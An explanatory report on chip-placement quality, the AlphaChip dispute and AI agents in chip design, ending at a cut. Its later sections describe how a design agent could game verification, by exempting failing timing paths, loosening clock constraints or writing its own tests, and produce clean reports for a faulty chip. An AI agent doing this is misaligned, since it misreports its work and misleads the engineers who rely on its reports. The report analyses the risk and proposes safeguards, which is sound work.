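The brackets mean rounding up, so the minimum is 1 for two pins and 2 for three or four. In the paper's small example, nine modules have six two-pin wires, two three-pin wires and two four-pin wires, so no placement can have a total below 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14. The original arrangement reaches 14 because the program adds only wires that can all be at their minimum in that arrangement. A placer then receives the netlist without the positions.

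Chang and colleagues tested four placers, one of them commercial, on 18 circuits with about 12,500 to 210,000 modules. On average, their layouts used 1.46 to 2.38 times the optimal wirelength, and the commercial placer's used 1.84 times. On circuits ten times larger, the average ratios rose by 0.04 to 0.25, although no placer finished every circuit.

These figures are over 20 years old and are weak evidence about today's placers. Even then, they may not have applied to real chips, because every wire in PEKO's optimal layout is short, while real circuits also have wires that must cross the block. Some placers may also have spread modules apart on purpose to leave room for routing, which counts as waste in PEKO. *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (Cong, Romesis and colleagues, 2023) describes two later sets of circuits that partly address these problems. One includes long-distance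 wires, and the other has more empty space and modules of very different sizes.

*FloorSet* (Mallappa, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024), from Intel, applies a similar idea to floorplanning, which shapes and positions the main blocks of a whole chip. *FloorSet* estimates that a chip with 120 blocks has about 10^250 possible floorplans. In one version of its dataset, a program cuts an outline into blocks that fill it completely, so nobody can reduce the area. The program then adds wires at random, connecting nearby blocks more often than distant ones. The block shapes and the number of connections follow statistics from real chips.

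FloorSet is therefore more realistic than PEKO, but its wirelength isn't proven to be optimal. Some of the random wires join distant blocks, so a different arrangement might need less wire. Mallappa and colleagues call the wirelength "near-optimal" but don't give a bound on how far it is from the optimum. In the simpler version, which has rectangular blocks and small gaps, the area is also only near-optimal.

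Later results show that the difference matters. Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Near-Optimal Floorplanning with Complex Design Constraints for Modern SoCs*, tried a new method on 11 of the simpler circuits. It used 2% more wire than the reference layouts on average. PARSAC, an annealing program, used 1.90 times as much wire as the new method. (The paper calls this a 90% reduction, but going from 1.90 to 1.00 is a reduction of about 47%.)

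The new method used less wire than the reference on two circuits. On one of them, which has 40 blocks, it used 3.3% less wire but 0.7% more area. On four other circuits, it used less area but more wire. Huang and colleagues set their own limits on the blocks' shapes, which may have helped the method. Even so, they seem wrong to call the references "theoretical optima", at least for wire and area taken separately.

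*Trinity* (2026) reports 0.4% less wire than the references, with 48 attempts per circuit. But it chose among the attempts using a score that depends on the reference's wirelength and area, which nobody would have for a new chip.

A FloorSet reference shows only what is achievable. A program whose layout uses nearly twice as much wire as the reference is clearly wasteful, but one that matches the reference could still be 1% or 10% above the optimum.

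The older GSRC and MCNC benchmarks have at most 300 blocks and don't come with a known optimal layout. Researchers are still finding better layouts for them. *RPolyPlan* (2026) reports that an earlier program used 6% more wire on average than its own, and *Chip Floorplanning Combining Convex and Non-convex Optimization* (2026) reports wirelength savings of about 1% and 3% over two strong competitors. Each improvement proves that the earlier layouts weren't optimal in wirelength, but it doesn't show how much further wirelength could be reduced.

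### Copying a circuit to expose waste

Hagen, Huang and Kahng (1995), in *Quantified Suboptimality of VLSI Layout Heuristics*, showed how to detect wasted wire without knowing the optimum. They join k copies of a circuit into a larger one and run the same placer on both. If the copies fit side by side and joining them adds no wire, repeating a placement of the small circuit k times gives a placement of the larger one. The larger circuit's minimum wire length is therefore at most k times the small one's.

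Let C(k) be the cost the placer reaches on k copies, and C*(k) the unknown optimum. Then:

C*(k) ≤ k × C*(1) ≤ k × C(1)

It follows that:

C(k) / C*(k) ≥ C(k) / (k × C(1))

The right-hand side contains only measured numbers. Subtracting 1 gives the scaling suboptimality:

α(k) = C(k) / (k × C(1)) − 1

If α(k) is 0.05, the placer's result on the larger circuit is at least 5% above the optimum.

In Hagen and colleagues' tests, the annealing placer TimberWolf used 40.35 times the area of one copy to place 36 copies, so α was 0.12. For GORDIAN-L, an analytical placer, α for wirelength reached 0.42 at 16 copies. Another researcher copied the circuits slightly differently and found that GORDIAN-L scaled almost perfectly, so the result can depend on how the copies are joined.

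In 2025 Cheng and colleagues did the same with a 7 nm version of Ariane that Google had published. They measured wirelength after a commercial tool had placed the standard cells. They didn't report α for the commercial macro placer, but it follows from their wirelengths.

| Macro placer | One copy (metres) | Four copies (metres) | α(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 0.939 | 3.893 | 0.037 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.804 | 3.424 | 0.064 |
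| RePlAce | 0.952 | 3.727 | −0.022 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 0.745 | 3.049 | 0.023 |

Repeating AlphaChip's single placement four times would take about 3.75 metres of wire, so its four-copy result wastes at least 0.14 metres. By the same calculation, annealing's result wastes at least 0.21 metres. Annealing has the worse α even though it used 12% less wire than AlphaChip on the four copies, because its single placement also used less wire and α compares the four-copy result with that placement.

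A positive α therefore reveals waste, but α can't be used to rank placers, because a placer that was equally bad at every size would score zero. RePlAce's negative α means only that this test detected no waste.

A known better placement can be stronger evidence. Because the commercial placer achieved 3.049 metres, AlphaChip's four-copy wirelength must have been at least 27% above the minimum, and annealing's at least 12%. Some of that extra wire may have helped reduce congestion and density, which both programs were also designed to do.

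### Choosing what to optimise

Less wire doesn't always make a better chip. For Ariane in a 45 nm technology, Cheng and colleagues' annealing placement had 15% less wire than a human expert's but two and a half times the total negative slack. *Advancing Placement* describes placement as a joint optimisation with logic, performance, clock and power distribution, routability and manufacturability.

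Suppose placement P uses 3.60 watts and can run with a clock period of 0.83 ns, while placement Q uses 3.80 watts and can run at 0.80 ns. To combine the two measures into one score, where lower is better, a company has to decide how many watts a nanosecond is worth. At 5 watts per nanosecond, P scores 3.60 + 5 × 0.83 = 7.75 and Q scores 7.80, so P is better. At 10 watts per nanosecond, P scores 11.90 and Q scores 11.80, so Q is better. A phone maker and a server maker might reasonably choose different weights, and a proof that P was optimal for one of them wouldn't show that it was optimal for the other.

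Even if engineers haven't agreed how to weight the measures, they can reject a placement when another is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. That often leaves several candidates, each with some advantage over the others.

Final power and timing are also harder to bound than wirelength. Half-perimeter wirelength has a simple formula, but final power, performance and area depend on thousands of later decisions by the layout tools. Proving that a placement minimizes AlphaChip's proxy cost wouldn't solve this, because the proxy cost predicts final results poorly among good placements.

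Most chips don't need the best placement. If a block fits its outline, meets its clock target at every corner and stays within its power budget, a customer may not notice any benefit from using 2% less wire.

Suppose a better placement would save 0.2 watts per chip, and a company plans to run 100,000 chips continuously for five years. The placement would save 876,000 kilowatt-hours, worth about $88,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Delaying the product by a month to find it would probably cost more. With ten million chips, the saving would be about $8.8 million, and a longer search might well pay for itself. Even then, the company would only need a placement that saves more than the search costs, which needn't be the best possible one.

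## What the AlphaChip dispute was about and what evidence it produced

Engineers can't compare a placement with the best possible one, so they compare it with other placements. The AlphaChip dispute is about such comparisons. In 2021 Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones on every key measure, including power, performance and area. They also reported that it beat two older methods, simulated annealing and RePlAce. Critics replied that human experts, simulated annealing and commercial software do better than AlphaChip.

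### The critics and Google's replies

The 2021 comparison with human designers used five TPU blocks, which Google has never released. Google published AlphaChip's code in January 2022, but supplied the proxy-cost calculation and the standard-cell placer only as compiled programs, which outsiders could run but not read.

That year a second group at Google wrote the paper *Stronger Baselines*. They gave annealing two extra kinds of move, and it usually found better placements than AlphaChip in less time. Google declined to publish the paper. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support the conclusions, and AlphaChip's developers showed the committee much better results from their own method.

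In 2023, Cheng and colleagues at UC San Diego ran the public code on three open processor designs in 45 nm and 12 nm processes. A commercial placer from Cadence did best overall, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip.

Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, used *Stronger Baselines* and the UC San Diego study to argue against the 2021 paper. The 2024 journal version, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, suggests why AlphaChip might do worse. AlphaChip fixes each macro's position before it places the next, while annealing can keep swapping them. AlphaChip's coarse grid may also hurt it. On one public circuit with many small macros, the grid spread them apart, and the layout needed 60% more wire than RePlAce's. Markov adds that the proxy cost contains no timing term, so any improvement in slack on five blocks may have been luck.

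In September 2024, Google published an addendum to the 2021 paper and released pre-trained weights that anyone could download. Two months later, in *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie and colleagues argued that the 2023 experiments hadn't tested the method Google uses. Their main complaint was about the lack of pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other blocks before placing a new one. Cheng and colleagues had started from random weights. On Ariane, AlphaChip needed 48 hours from random weights to approach the quality a pre-trained version reached in six.

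Goldie and colleagues also said the 2023 study used too little computing power and, on at least four of the six test cases, stopped training before the results levelled off. They objected to its use of older manufacturing processes too. Below 10 nm, factories typically print some layers in several passes, and wiring becomes congested at lower densities. AlphaChip's weights for congestion and density might therefore need adjusting for a 45 nm chip.

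Markov responds to the objection about pre-training by pointing out that in June 2023 Google's repository still said that Google couldn't share the pre-trained model. An earlier version of the repository's instructions described results from scratch as "comparable or better" than the published ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore had reason to think they were following Google's directions. But they still left out a step that Google uses on real chips, so their first study couldn't show how well AlphaChip works with pre-training.

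Both sides have interests in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped develop AlphaChip, and their reply lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Cheng and Kahng co-authored RePlAce, and they thank Cadence and Synopsys for policy changes that let them share their methods and results. Goldie and colleagues say Markov held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*. They say his article disclosed neither. If he did co-write *Stronger Baselines*, one of the two studies he treated as separate evidence was partly his own.

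### The updated UC San Diego study

Cheng and colleagues then repeated and extended their tests in a peer-reviewed study, last revised in November 2025. They changed the experiments to address Google's objections.

| Google's objection to the 2023 study | Change in the updated study | What still differs from Google's use |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | AlphaChip started from Google's released weights | Google's weights come from TPU blocks, which may be unlike the test designs |
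| 26 programs generating practice placements instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | 256 programs and 8 GPUs | Half of Google's number of each |
| Training stopped too early | Up to 400 rounds instead of 200 | Some runs still failed to converge |
| Only 45 nm and 12 nm processes | Two kinds of 7 nm test added | One uses an academic model, and the other lacks timing data |

Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap for any of these objections, which seems too strong. The shortage of GPUs probably matters least, because Google's researchers recommended an eight-GPU setup in 2022. Cheng and colleagues also checked their setup on the one 7 nm design that Google released. Their pre-trained run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's run in the repository, so they were probably running AlphaChip correctly.

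The main comparison used three open-source designs: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324). Cheng and colleagues laid out each one in an open 45 nm process, a commercial 12 nm process from GlobalFoundries and the academic 7 nm model ASAP7, which made nine cases. They compared AlphaChip, with and without pre-training, to annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's placer and human experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego.

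They also strengthened the annealing program. It now runs 80 searches at once and pauses them nine times. At each pause it keeps the eight best placements and copies them over the others.

Whatever had placed the macros, the same Cadence tool then placed the standard cells, built the clock tree, routed the wires and optimised the result. The measurements come from these routed layouts. For BlackParrot in the 45 nm process, they were:

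| Macro placer | Wire (metres) | Worst slack (ns) | Total negative slack (ns) | Proxy cost | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | −0.230 | −1,487 | 0.970 | 21,507 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 47.8 | −0.205 | −1,203 | 1.057 | 19,068 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | −0.230 | −3,013 | 0.878 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | −0.191 | −868 | 1.151 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's placer | 23.1 | −0.144 | −356 | 1.024 | 2.6 |
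| Human expert | 25.9 | −0.097 | −322 | 1.263 | none |

Cadence's placer gave the shortest routed wires in eight of the nine cases, and in the ninth its wires were 2% longer than annealing's. On the two larger designs, the human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip on cell area, wire length, power, worst slack and total negative slack in five of six cases. In the sixth they lost only on cell area, by about 0.05%. The experts' layouts had less total negative slack than pre-trained AlphaChip's in all nine cases, and they spent under 12 hours on each design.

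AlphaChip did better against annealing. Cheng and colleagues write that the pre-trained version had less total negative slack than annealing in six of nine cases, although their main table seems to support only five. Annealing produced shorter wires in seven cases and a lower proxy cost in six.

The CPU-hours in the table count each GPU as ten CPUs. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing by that count. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run $36. A chip company could easily afford $2,100 for a better layout, but AlphaChip's layout had longer wires than the one from annealing.

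Google was partly right about pre-training. Pre-training cut BlackParrot's wire length by 31% in the 45 nm process, and without it AlphaChip failed to converge on MemPool Group in ASAP7. On Ariane, though, AlphaChip took about as long to reach a good placement with pre-training as without it.

Google says in its addendum that AlphaChip has placed production blocks with over 500 macros. The four joined copies of Ariane from the scaling test have 532 macros in total. AlphaChip failed to converge on this design when trained from scratch. Starting from Google's weights, it finished after 189 hours. Annealing took ten hours, reached a lower proxy cost and used less wire.

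The newer data favour Google on whether AlphaChip needed starting positions from a commercial tool. Google's flow used the tool's cell positions to adjust the standard-cell clusters before AlphaChip started. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues had found that these positions could shorten the wires by up to 10%, so the tool seemed to deserve some of the credit. Goldie and colleagues replied with a test on one TPU block, which used slightly less wire without the positions. A reader commenting on *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM objected that the block was so sparsely filled that a bad placement was unlikely. But when Cheng and colleagues repeated their own test with the newer code on Ariane in ASAP7, all four runs without useful starting positions had less wire than the normal run.

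### How much the timing results vary

AlphaChip's total negative slack changes a lot from one run to the next. Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane in ASAP7. The proxy costs were all within about 3% of each other, but total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 ns. Three of the runs used the same random seed, which should produce identical results, but their slack still ranged from −164 to −355 ns.

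Annealing's timing results ranged from −37 to −141 ns over ten seeds. The main comparison used the default seed, which happened to give the worst result, −141. Pre-trained AlphaChip scored −105 in its single run and so counted as the winner, but five of the ten annealing runs were better than that. A count of five or six wins out of nine, mostly from single runs, is therefore weak evidence either way about whether AlphaChip is better than annealing at timing.

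The wirelength results are much more reliable. On the same design, annealing averaged 0.898 metres of wire, with a standard deviation of 0.005 metres, while AlphaChip trained from scratch averaged 1.008 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.015 metres.

### Proxy cost and final quality

In the BlackParrot table, the human expert's placement has the worst proxy cost but the best timing. Annealing's placement has the best proxy cost but the most total negative slack. Anyone choosing a layout by proxy cost would have picked annealing's over the expert's.

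To test the proxy cost more systematically, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip placements of Ariane in ASAP7 and ran the full layout tools on each. They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of layouts and asks whether the one with the better proxy cost also has the better final result:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means the proxy cost predicts the order of two layouts no better than chance. The correlation was 0.40 for routed wirelength, 0.32 for power, 0.09 for total negative slack and 0.05 for worst slack. Ignoring ties, 0.05 means the layout with the lower proxy cost had the better worst slack in about 53% of pairs. With only 30 layouts, chance often produces a value that far from zero.

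Goldie and colleagues had already disputed a similar test in the 2023 study. They noted that nearly all the correlations between the overall proxy cost and the final measures were positive, though weak, and that machine learning often works with noisy targets, as when language models learn by guessing the next word. They also objected that the test covered one design and left out placements with high proxy costs.

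Leaving out bad placements tends to lower a correlation, so the proxy cost may still separate terrible placements from decent ones well. But a trained placer mostly chooses between decent placements, and on this design the proxy cost gave almost no help in finding those with better timing. This also weakens one of the critics' arguments, because annealing's lower proxy costs show that it minimises the proxy better but are poor evidence that its chips would be faster.

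Some 2026 work on learned placement tries to address this weakness. *DiversePlace* (2026) calls reinforcement learning for macros "inherently proxy-driven" and argues that the placement with the best score may not be the most useful one, so a placer should produce a varied set of good candidates for the later tools to try. This makes sense if the score can't rank good placements, but it requires several full layout runs. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* favours learning the reward from experts' layouts. A program that copies the experts' moves can drift further from them with each macro, while a learned reward may capture more of what they were aiming for.

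Other researchers have changed the search itself. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) uses an evolutionary method. It also describes MaskRegulate, a 2024 system that learns to improve an existing placement and is rewarded partly for regular arrangements. Success with any of these methods wouldn't confirm the 2021 claim, which was about a particular program and score. Cheng and colleagues also complain that the reported results for many learned placers since 2021 cover only old contest circuits and don't include power or timing measured after routing.

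### The same layouts, judged for correctness

Neither Markov nor Cheng and colleagues argue that AlphaChip's layouts break the factory's rules or compute the wrong function. In the updated study, the layout tool found no rule violations after routing in eight of the nine cases, whichever method had placed the macros. In the ninth, MemPool Group in ASAP7, every layout had spacing violations, fewer than 200 in each. Cheng and colleagues traced them to a few macro pins covered by a blockage layer, so moving the macros wouldn't have helped.

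Every layout in the main comparison missed its target clock, including the Ariane layouts in the 45 nm process. For BlackParrot in the same process, the target period was 1.30 ns. Adding each layout's worst violation to that target gives the shortest period it could meet, which was about 1.40 ns for the human expert's layout, 1.44 ns for Cadence's, and 1.53 ns for AlphaChip's and annealing's. If a product needed a period of 1.45 ns, the human expert's and Cadence's layouts would pass and the other two would fail. At 1.55 ns, all four would pass, so the timing check would not distinguish between them.

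These results fall well short of signoff. The violation counts came from the layout tool's check of its own output, not from the factory's full rule deck. The study doesn't report LVS or equivalence checks. In the 45 nm and 7 nm cases, the memories were stand-ins with an outline and pins but no working circuit, so no factory could have made those chips.

Google has released little about rule violations in its layouts. CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement*, a report on a Google talk, says that AlphaChip placed the TPU v4 in 24 hours, while an engineer needed six to eight weeks. AlphaChip's placement had 3% less wire and 23 more rule violations than the engineer's. Engineers presumably repaired the violations before tape-out, as they do with human placements.

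### What use in production shows

Google had used its methods to design the next TPU by June 2021, according to an update to a post by Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goldie and colleagues later gave a fuller list, which includes 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p, 25 of Trillium, and seven of Axion, a general-purpose processor. A chip team has to sign off every block before tape-out, so all of these layouts were acceptable.

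Markov doubts that production use shows more than that. He argues that companies often use their own tools even when better ones exist, and that blocks which don't limit the chip's speed are good places to use them. Goldie and colleagues reply that they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, and that Google wouldn't put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper.

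Google's engineers have used AlphaChip on a rising number of blocks, which suggests that they were satisfied with it. But Google hasn't said how many blocks AlphaChip attempted, or which other placers the engineers tried on the blocks where they used it. The engineers may also have chosen some of its layouts because they were ready in a day instead of several weeks, which would be a real advantage but wouldn't make the layouts better than human ones.

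A blind test that Google ran in May 2020 is stronger evidence. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible for it ranked placements from AlphaChip, human experts and two commercial tools by their final measurements, without knowing who or what had made them. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. It also came first more often than the human experts. Luck is unlikely to explain the result against the first tool, because an equally good tool would win at least 13 of the 17 decided blocks only about 2% of the time.

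Google has published only the totals from this test. It hasn't named the tools, because standard licences forbid public comparisons. Outsiders don't know who configured the tools or how well.

The results of Google's blind test and the UC San Diego study could both be right. AlphaChip had been trained on TPU blocks, so it may have been unusually good at placing similar ones. Markov also infers from the peer reviews and from advice by Google's engineers that TPU blocks are less crowded than typical commercial ones. The UC San Diego designs filled 68% of their outlines. No one outside Google can test either explanation without access to the TPU blocks.

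### A test that could settle it

The easiest test would be for Google to run AlphaChip on the public designs with its own engineers, pre-training and computing power, and publish the coordinates. Outsiders' results are always open to the objection that they ran the program badly. For example, Patrick Madden of Binghamton University found that AlphaChip's layouts used on average 35% more wire than RePlAce's over 18 public circuits, but he had to rely on UC San Diego's runs. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results in 2024 and didn't get any.

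A fuller test would need a neutral laboratory and perhaps 20 blocks, some of them from TPUs under a confidentiality agreement. Each team would submit only macro coordinates, so nobody would have to reveal a method. Madden had made a similar point to Communications of the ACM about public benchmarks: everyone can keep a "secret sauce" and still show the results. The laboratory would then:

- run the same layout tools and the factory's signoff checks on every placement, with clock targets that at least some layouts can meet;
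- hide the placers' names until it had ranked the results;
- repeat each placer several times and publish every run, including the failures;
- report the computing each placer used, with pre-training listed separately.

The teams would have to agree beforehand how much extra power use to accept for a faster clock, and the commercial vendors would have to allow publication. Cadence has already let Cheng and colleagues publish their scripts for its tools, so getting permission may be less of an obstacle than it was in 2020.

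If AlphaChip won clearly on both the TPU blocks and the open designs, the 2021 claim would stand and the UC San Diego results would need another explanation. If it lost on both, Google could still say that its layouts work, but not that they are superhuman. If it won on the TPU blocks but lost on the open designs, it would be a good tool for Google's chips but a poor choice for most other companies.

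## When AI also writes the design that the checks compare against

AlphaChip outputs only coordinates, so the RTL, the timing constraints and the rule deck for its layouts come from someone else. Since 2025, researchers and companies have built agents that do much more of the design work. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, runs other software and uses the results to decide the next step. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes a group of agents that write RTL, check it, generate the settings for an open-source layout flow and run the flow.

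Some agents also produce the files used for checking. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes one that, with guidance from engineers, designs processors and writes their testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit and compare the outputs with expected values. *LATCH* (2026) notes that language-model systems often try to meet a clock target by rerunning the tools with different settings or constraints. NVIDIA says DRC-Coder writes the checking code for a design rule in four minutes on average instead of weeks, and that it got a perfect score in the company's own test.

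If one agent writes both the RTL and the tests, a pass shows only that they agree with each other.

### The loop in Siemens's agent

Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) describes a system in which conventional tools check every step an agent takes. The agent proposes a change, and a tool such as a timing analyser tests it. If the change fails, the agent reads the report and tries something else. For placement 2 of the small circuit, it might enlarge the OR gate, which only raises the slack from −0.03 to −0.01 ns, and then move the macro, which raises it to +0.17 ns.

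Checking each step is sensible when using a language model, which can produce a plausible but wrong repair. It also keeps one mistake from affecting later steps. But the tool can only check the design against the files it receives, and the agent may have written some of them.

Siemens's main example is library characterization, which produces the tables of gate delays that timing tools use. An engineer asks the agent to characterize the libraries and fix any problems, adding "I am going to bed and will not be available to answer any questions." According to Siemens (2026), the agent both generates and verifies the tables. Hertz (2026), in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows*, warns that the timing tool cannot detect a bad entry and can therefore pass a chip that will be too slow.

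Suppose the table lists the delay of the small circuit's OR gate as 0.19 ns instead of 0.23 ns. Placement 2 now has a slack of +0.01 ns and passes, even though nobody has moved the macro. A detailed simulation of the gate would probably expose the error if it used the factory's transistor models and the agent couldn't edit them.

Siemens says its agents also learn from the results. *SiliconGym* (2026) lists research systems that use simulation results and measurements of power, performance and area as rewards during training. Repeatable tools make this easier, but if a tool fails to detect some flaw, training will also reward designs that exploit that failure.

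### What Cadence and Synopsys leave to people

Cadence and Synopsys sell agents that work similarly, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*. Cadence's ChipStack writes, tests and debugs RTL, and its InnoStack runs experiments from synthesis to late layout changes. Synopsys's AgentEngineer turns a specification into RTL and testbenches, and other agents operate the company's layout tools.

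Cadence and Synopsys both rate their agents on five-level scales of autonomy. At Level 5, Cadence expects an agent to take a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention". Rob Knoth of Cadence called a June 2026 demonstration "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and put most of the company's agents at "advanced Level 4". Synopsys also claims Level 5 for some agents, but says humans must always be involved. Anand Thiruvengadam, a product director at Synopsys, said "the crucial approval checkpoints are still going to be human-driven". These statements don't specify whether a person must approve every timing exception or only look at a clean report at the end.

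The companies' speed claims are hard to compare. Cadence says one round of RTL validation fell from five weeks to less than a day, making it over 40 times faster. Synopsys claims a similar task runs up to 50 times faster than in its own older flow. For the whole job from specification to verified RTL, though, Synopsys claims a gain of two times, or up to five in some cases. Fujitsu reported a 10% to 30% gain in productivity when writing RTL with Synopsys's agents. All these figures come from the vendors or their customers.

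The large and small numbers could both be right. If a six-month project includes one five-week validation round, cutting that round to a day shortens the project by less than a fifth.

### Verkor's processor

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that an agent from their company, Verkor, built a small processor called VerCore in 12 hours from a 219-word brief. The agent wrote a design proposal, the RTL and a testbench for each module, then ran open-source tools to produce a layout.

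People supplied the most important reference. VerCore runs programs written for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, and the agent had access to Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator. The agent ran the same programs on VerCore and Spike and compared the values each wrote to registers and memory. In one test, VerCore wrote to register 5 where Spike had written to register 2. The agent traced this to an instruction that VerCore had fetched after a jump and should have discarded. A testbench based on the agent's own understanding of RISC-V might have contained the same mistake.

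The brief still had to be very precise. Without a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced much slower processors, which would still have matched Spike's results.

Krishna and colleagues call the layout "tape-out ready", which is too strong. VerCore reached 1.48 GHz instead of the 1.6 GHz in the brief, and the team reports no DRC, LVS or equivalence checks and no outside review. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic process model, so no factory could make it as it stands.

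*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a later version of the agent that writes its own specification. The agent spent about 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing a language model's working memory. People again supplied a software version as the reference, but the circuit used less precise arithmetic, so its results differed slightly from the software's. Each difference could be harmless rounding or a bug, and the agent appears to have decided which it was. It accepted most of the differences and found one real bug, in a unit that calculates exponentials. Its decisions would have been easier to check if someone else had set a tolerance beforehand.

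The accelerator has a layout for an FPGA, but Verkor hasn't manufactured it as a chip. Krishna and colleagues say human review is now the main bottleneck, so there may be pressure to do less of it.

### Architect Labs' Redwood

Two human architects wrote a high-level specification for Redwood, an AI accelerator from the startup Architect Labs. *Redwood* (2026) says the company's AI system then produced the RTL, test environments, formal proofs and firmware in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification.

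Architect Labs reports 95% coverage for every block, based on commercial tools, its own proof software and tests on hardware. Coverage usually means the share of a design that the tests exercise. It doesn't measure whether the expected results are right, and here the AI system wrote both the tests and the design. The company used independent commercial tools to run tests and proofs that weren't independent of the company.

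Architect Labs' AI-designed chip, Redwood, runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz, according to *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026). It can run real language models, so the design can't be badly broken. But the company hasn't taped it out, so its claim of 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia module is based on comparing a projection for a Samsung 8 nm process with measurements of a real product.

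### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running language models, has been fabricated. According to OpenAI (2026), its own team designed the chip, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, and OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design and optimisation.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says AI explored possible implementations, shortened verification loops and improved the arithmetic circuits. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI reduced the area of the matrix units by 10% and of another set of arithmetic units by 8%. Arithmetic circuits are among the hardest to prove equivalent, and OpenAI hasn't explained how anyone checked the new ones.

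It is also unclear how much time AI saved. OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic between customers' chips, which could also explain the speed.

The best evidence that Jalapeño works comes from running it. Shan and colleagues watched the speed tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that three models scored about as well on a set of maths problems as they did on Nvidia chips. OpenAI supplied the numbers and chose the conditions, but the tests ran on real chips with outsiders present. In August 2026 OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production, and a second version was in the factory.

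### Two ways to remove a 0.03 ns violation

Suppose an agent receives placement 2 with instructions to produce a clean timing report. It can move the macro, or it can exempt the path from the timing check with one line in the constraints file:

set_false_path -from A -to B

The agent could also allow the signal two clock periods, or lengthen the period from 1.00 to 1.10 ns.

| Agent's change | Slack with the agent's constraints (ns) | Slack with the original constraints (ns) |
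|---|---|---|
| Move the macro | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Exempt the path | none reported | −0.03 |
| Allow two clock periods | +0.97 | −0.03 |
| Lengthen the clock period | +0.07 | −0.03 |

All four changes produce a clean report, but only moving the macro fixes the chip. DRC, LVS and equivalence checking wouldn't catch the other three, because none of those checks uses the timing constraints.

Moving the macro means running placement and routing again, which can take hours or days on a real block, while editing the file takes seconds. An agent rewarded for clean reports and short runs would therefore tend to learn to edit the file. It could also add the exemption by mistake, since language models are still poor at identifying false paths.

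Someone could catch all three edits by repeating the analysis with the original constraints. Banning exceptions would be too strict, because many designs need some. An agent could instead propose each exception with a reason, and a separate tool could test it. In the small circuit, changing a from 0 to 1 changes the output when b is 1 and c is 0, so the path is in use. A SAT solver could find this counterexample almost instantly. The two-period exception is harder to test, because it depends on when the rest of the chip reads register B.

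### Has anyone caught an agent doing this?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often hardware agents exempt failing paths without good reason. The nearest evidence is a warning in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) that an agent with full access to test results may fit its RTL to those tests instead of the intended behaviour. The paper adds that existing benchmarks for RTL agents generally can't detect this, and proposes giving agents some results for debugging while keeping other tests for the final score.

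Several recent benchmarks already take precautions. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), agents see a test with one set of inputs, while a hidden testbench with many more determines whether the design is correct. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) gives credit for low power or area only after a design passes hidden checks. Wang and colleagues check both the function of a rewritten design and its latency, the number of clock ticks it takes to produce a result. Without the latency check, an agent could meet the clock target by spreading the same work over more ticks.

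These precautions make the scores more trustworthy, but they also prevent researchers from seeing whether an agent would misuse the constraints if it could edit them. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents an editable constraints file and a clock target that no layout can meet. Any report that the layout met the target would then be false, and researchers could count how many agents produced one and how many admitted failure.

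An agent can pass weak tests without trying to game them. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined the testbenches that came with a collection of hardware projects. Valid Verilog from language models passed them 95% to 97% of the time. But the median testbench exercised only about 67% of the design and contained one explicit check of a result, so a pass was very little evidence that the code was correct.

### When the design and the test share a mistake

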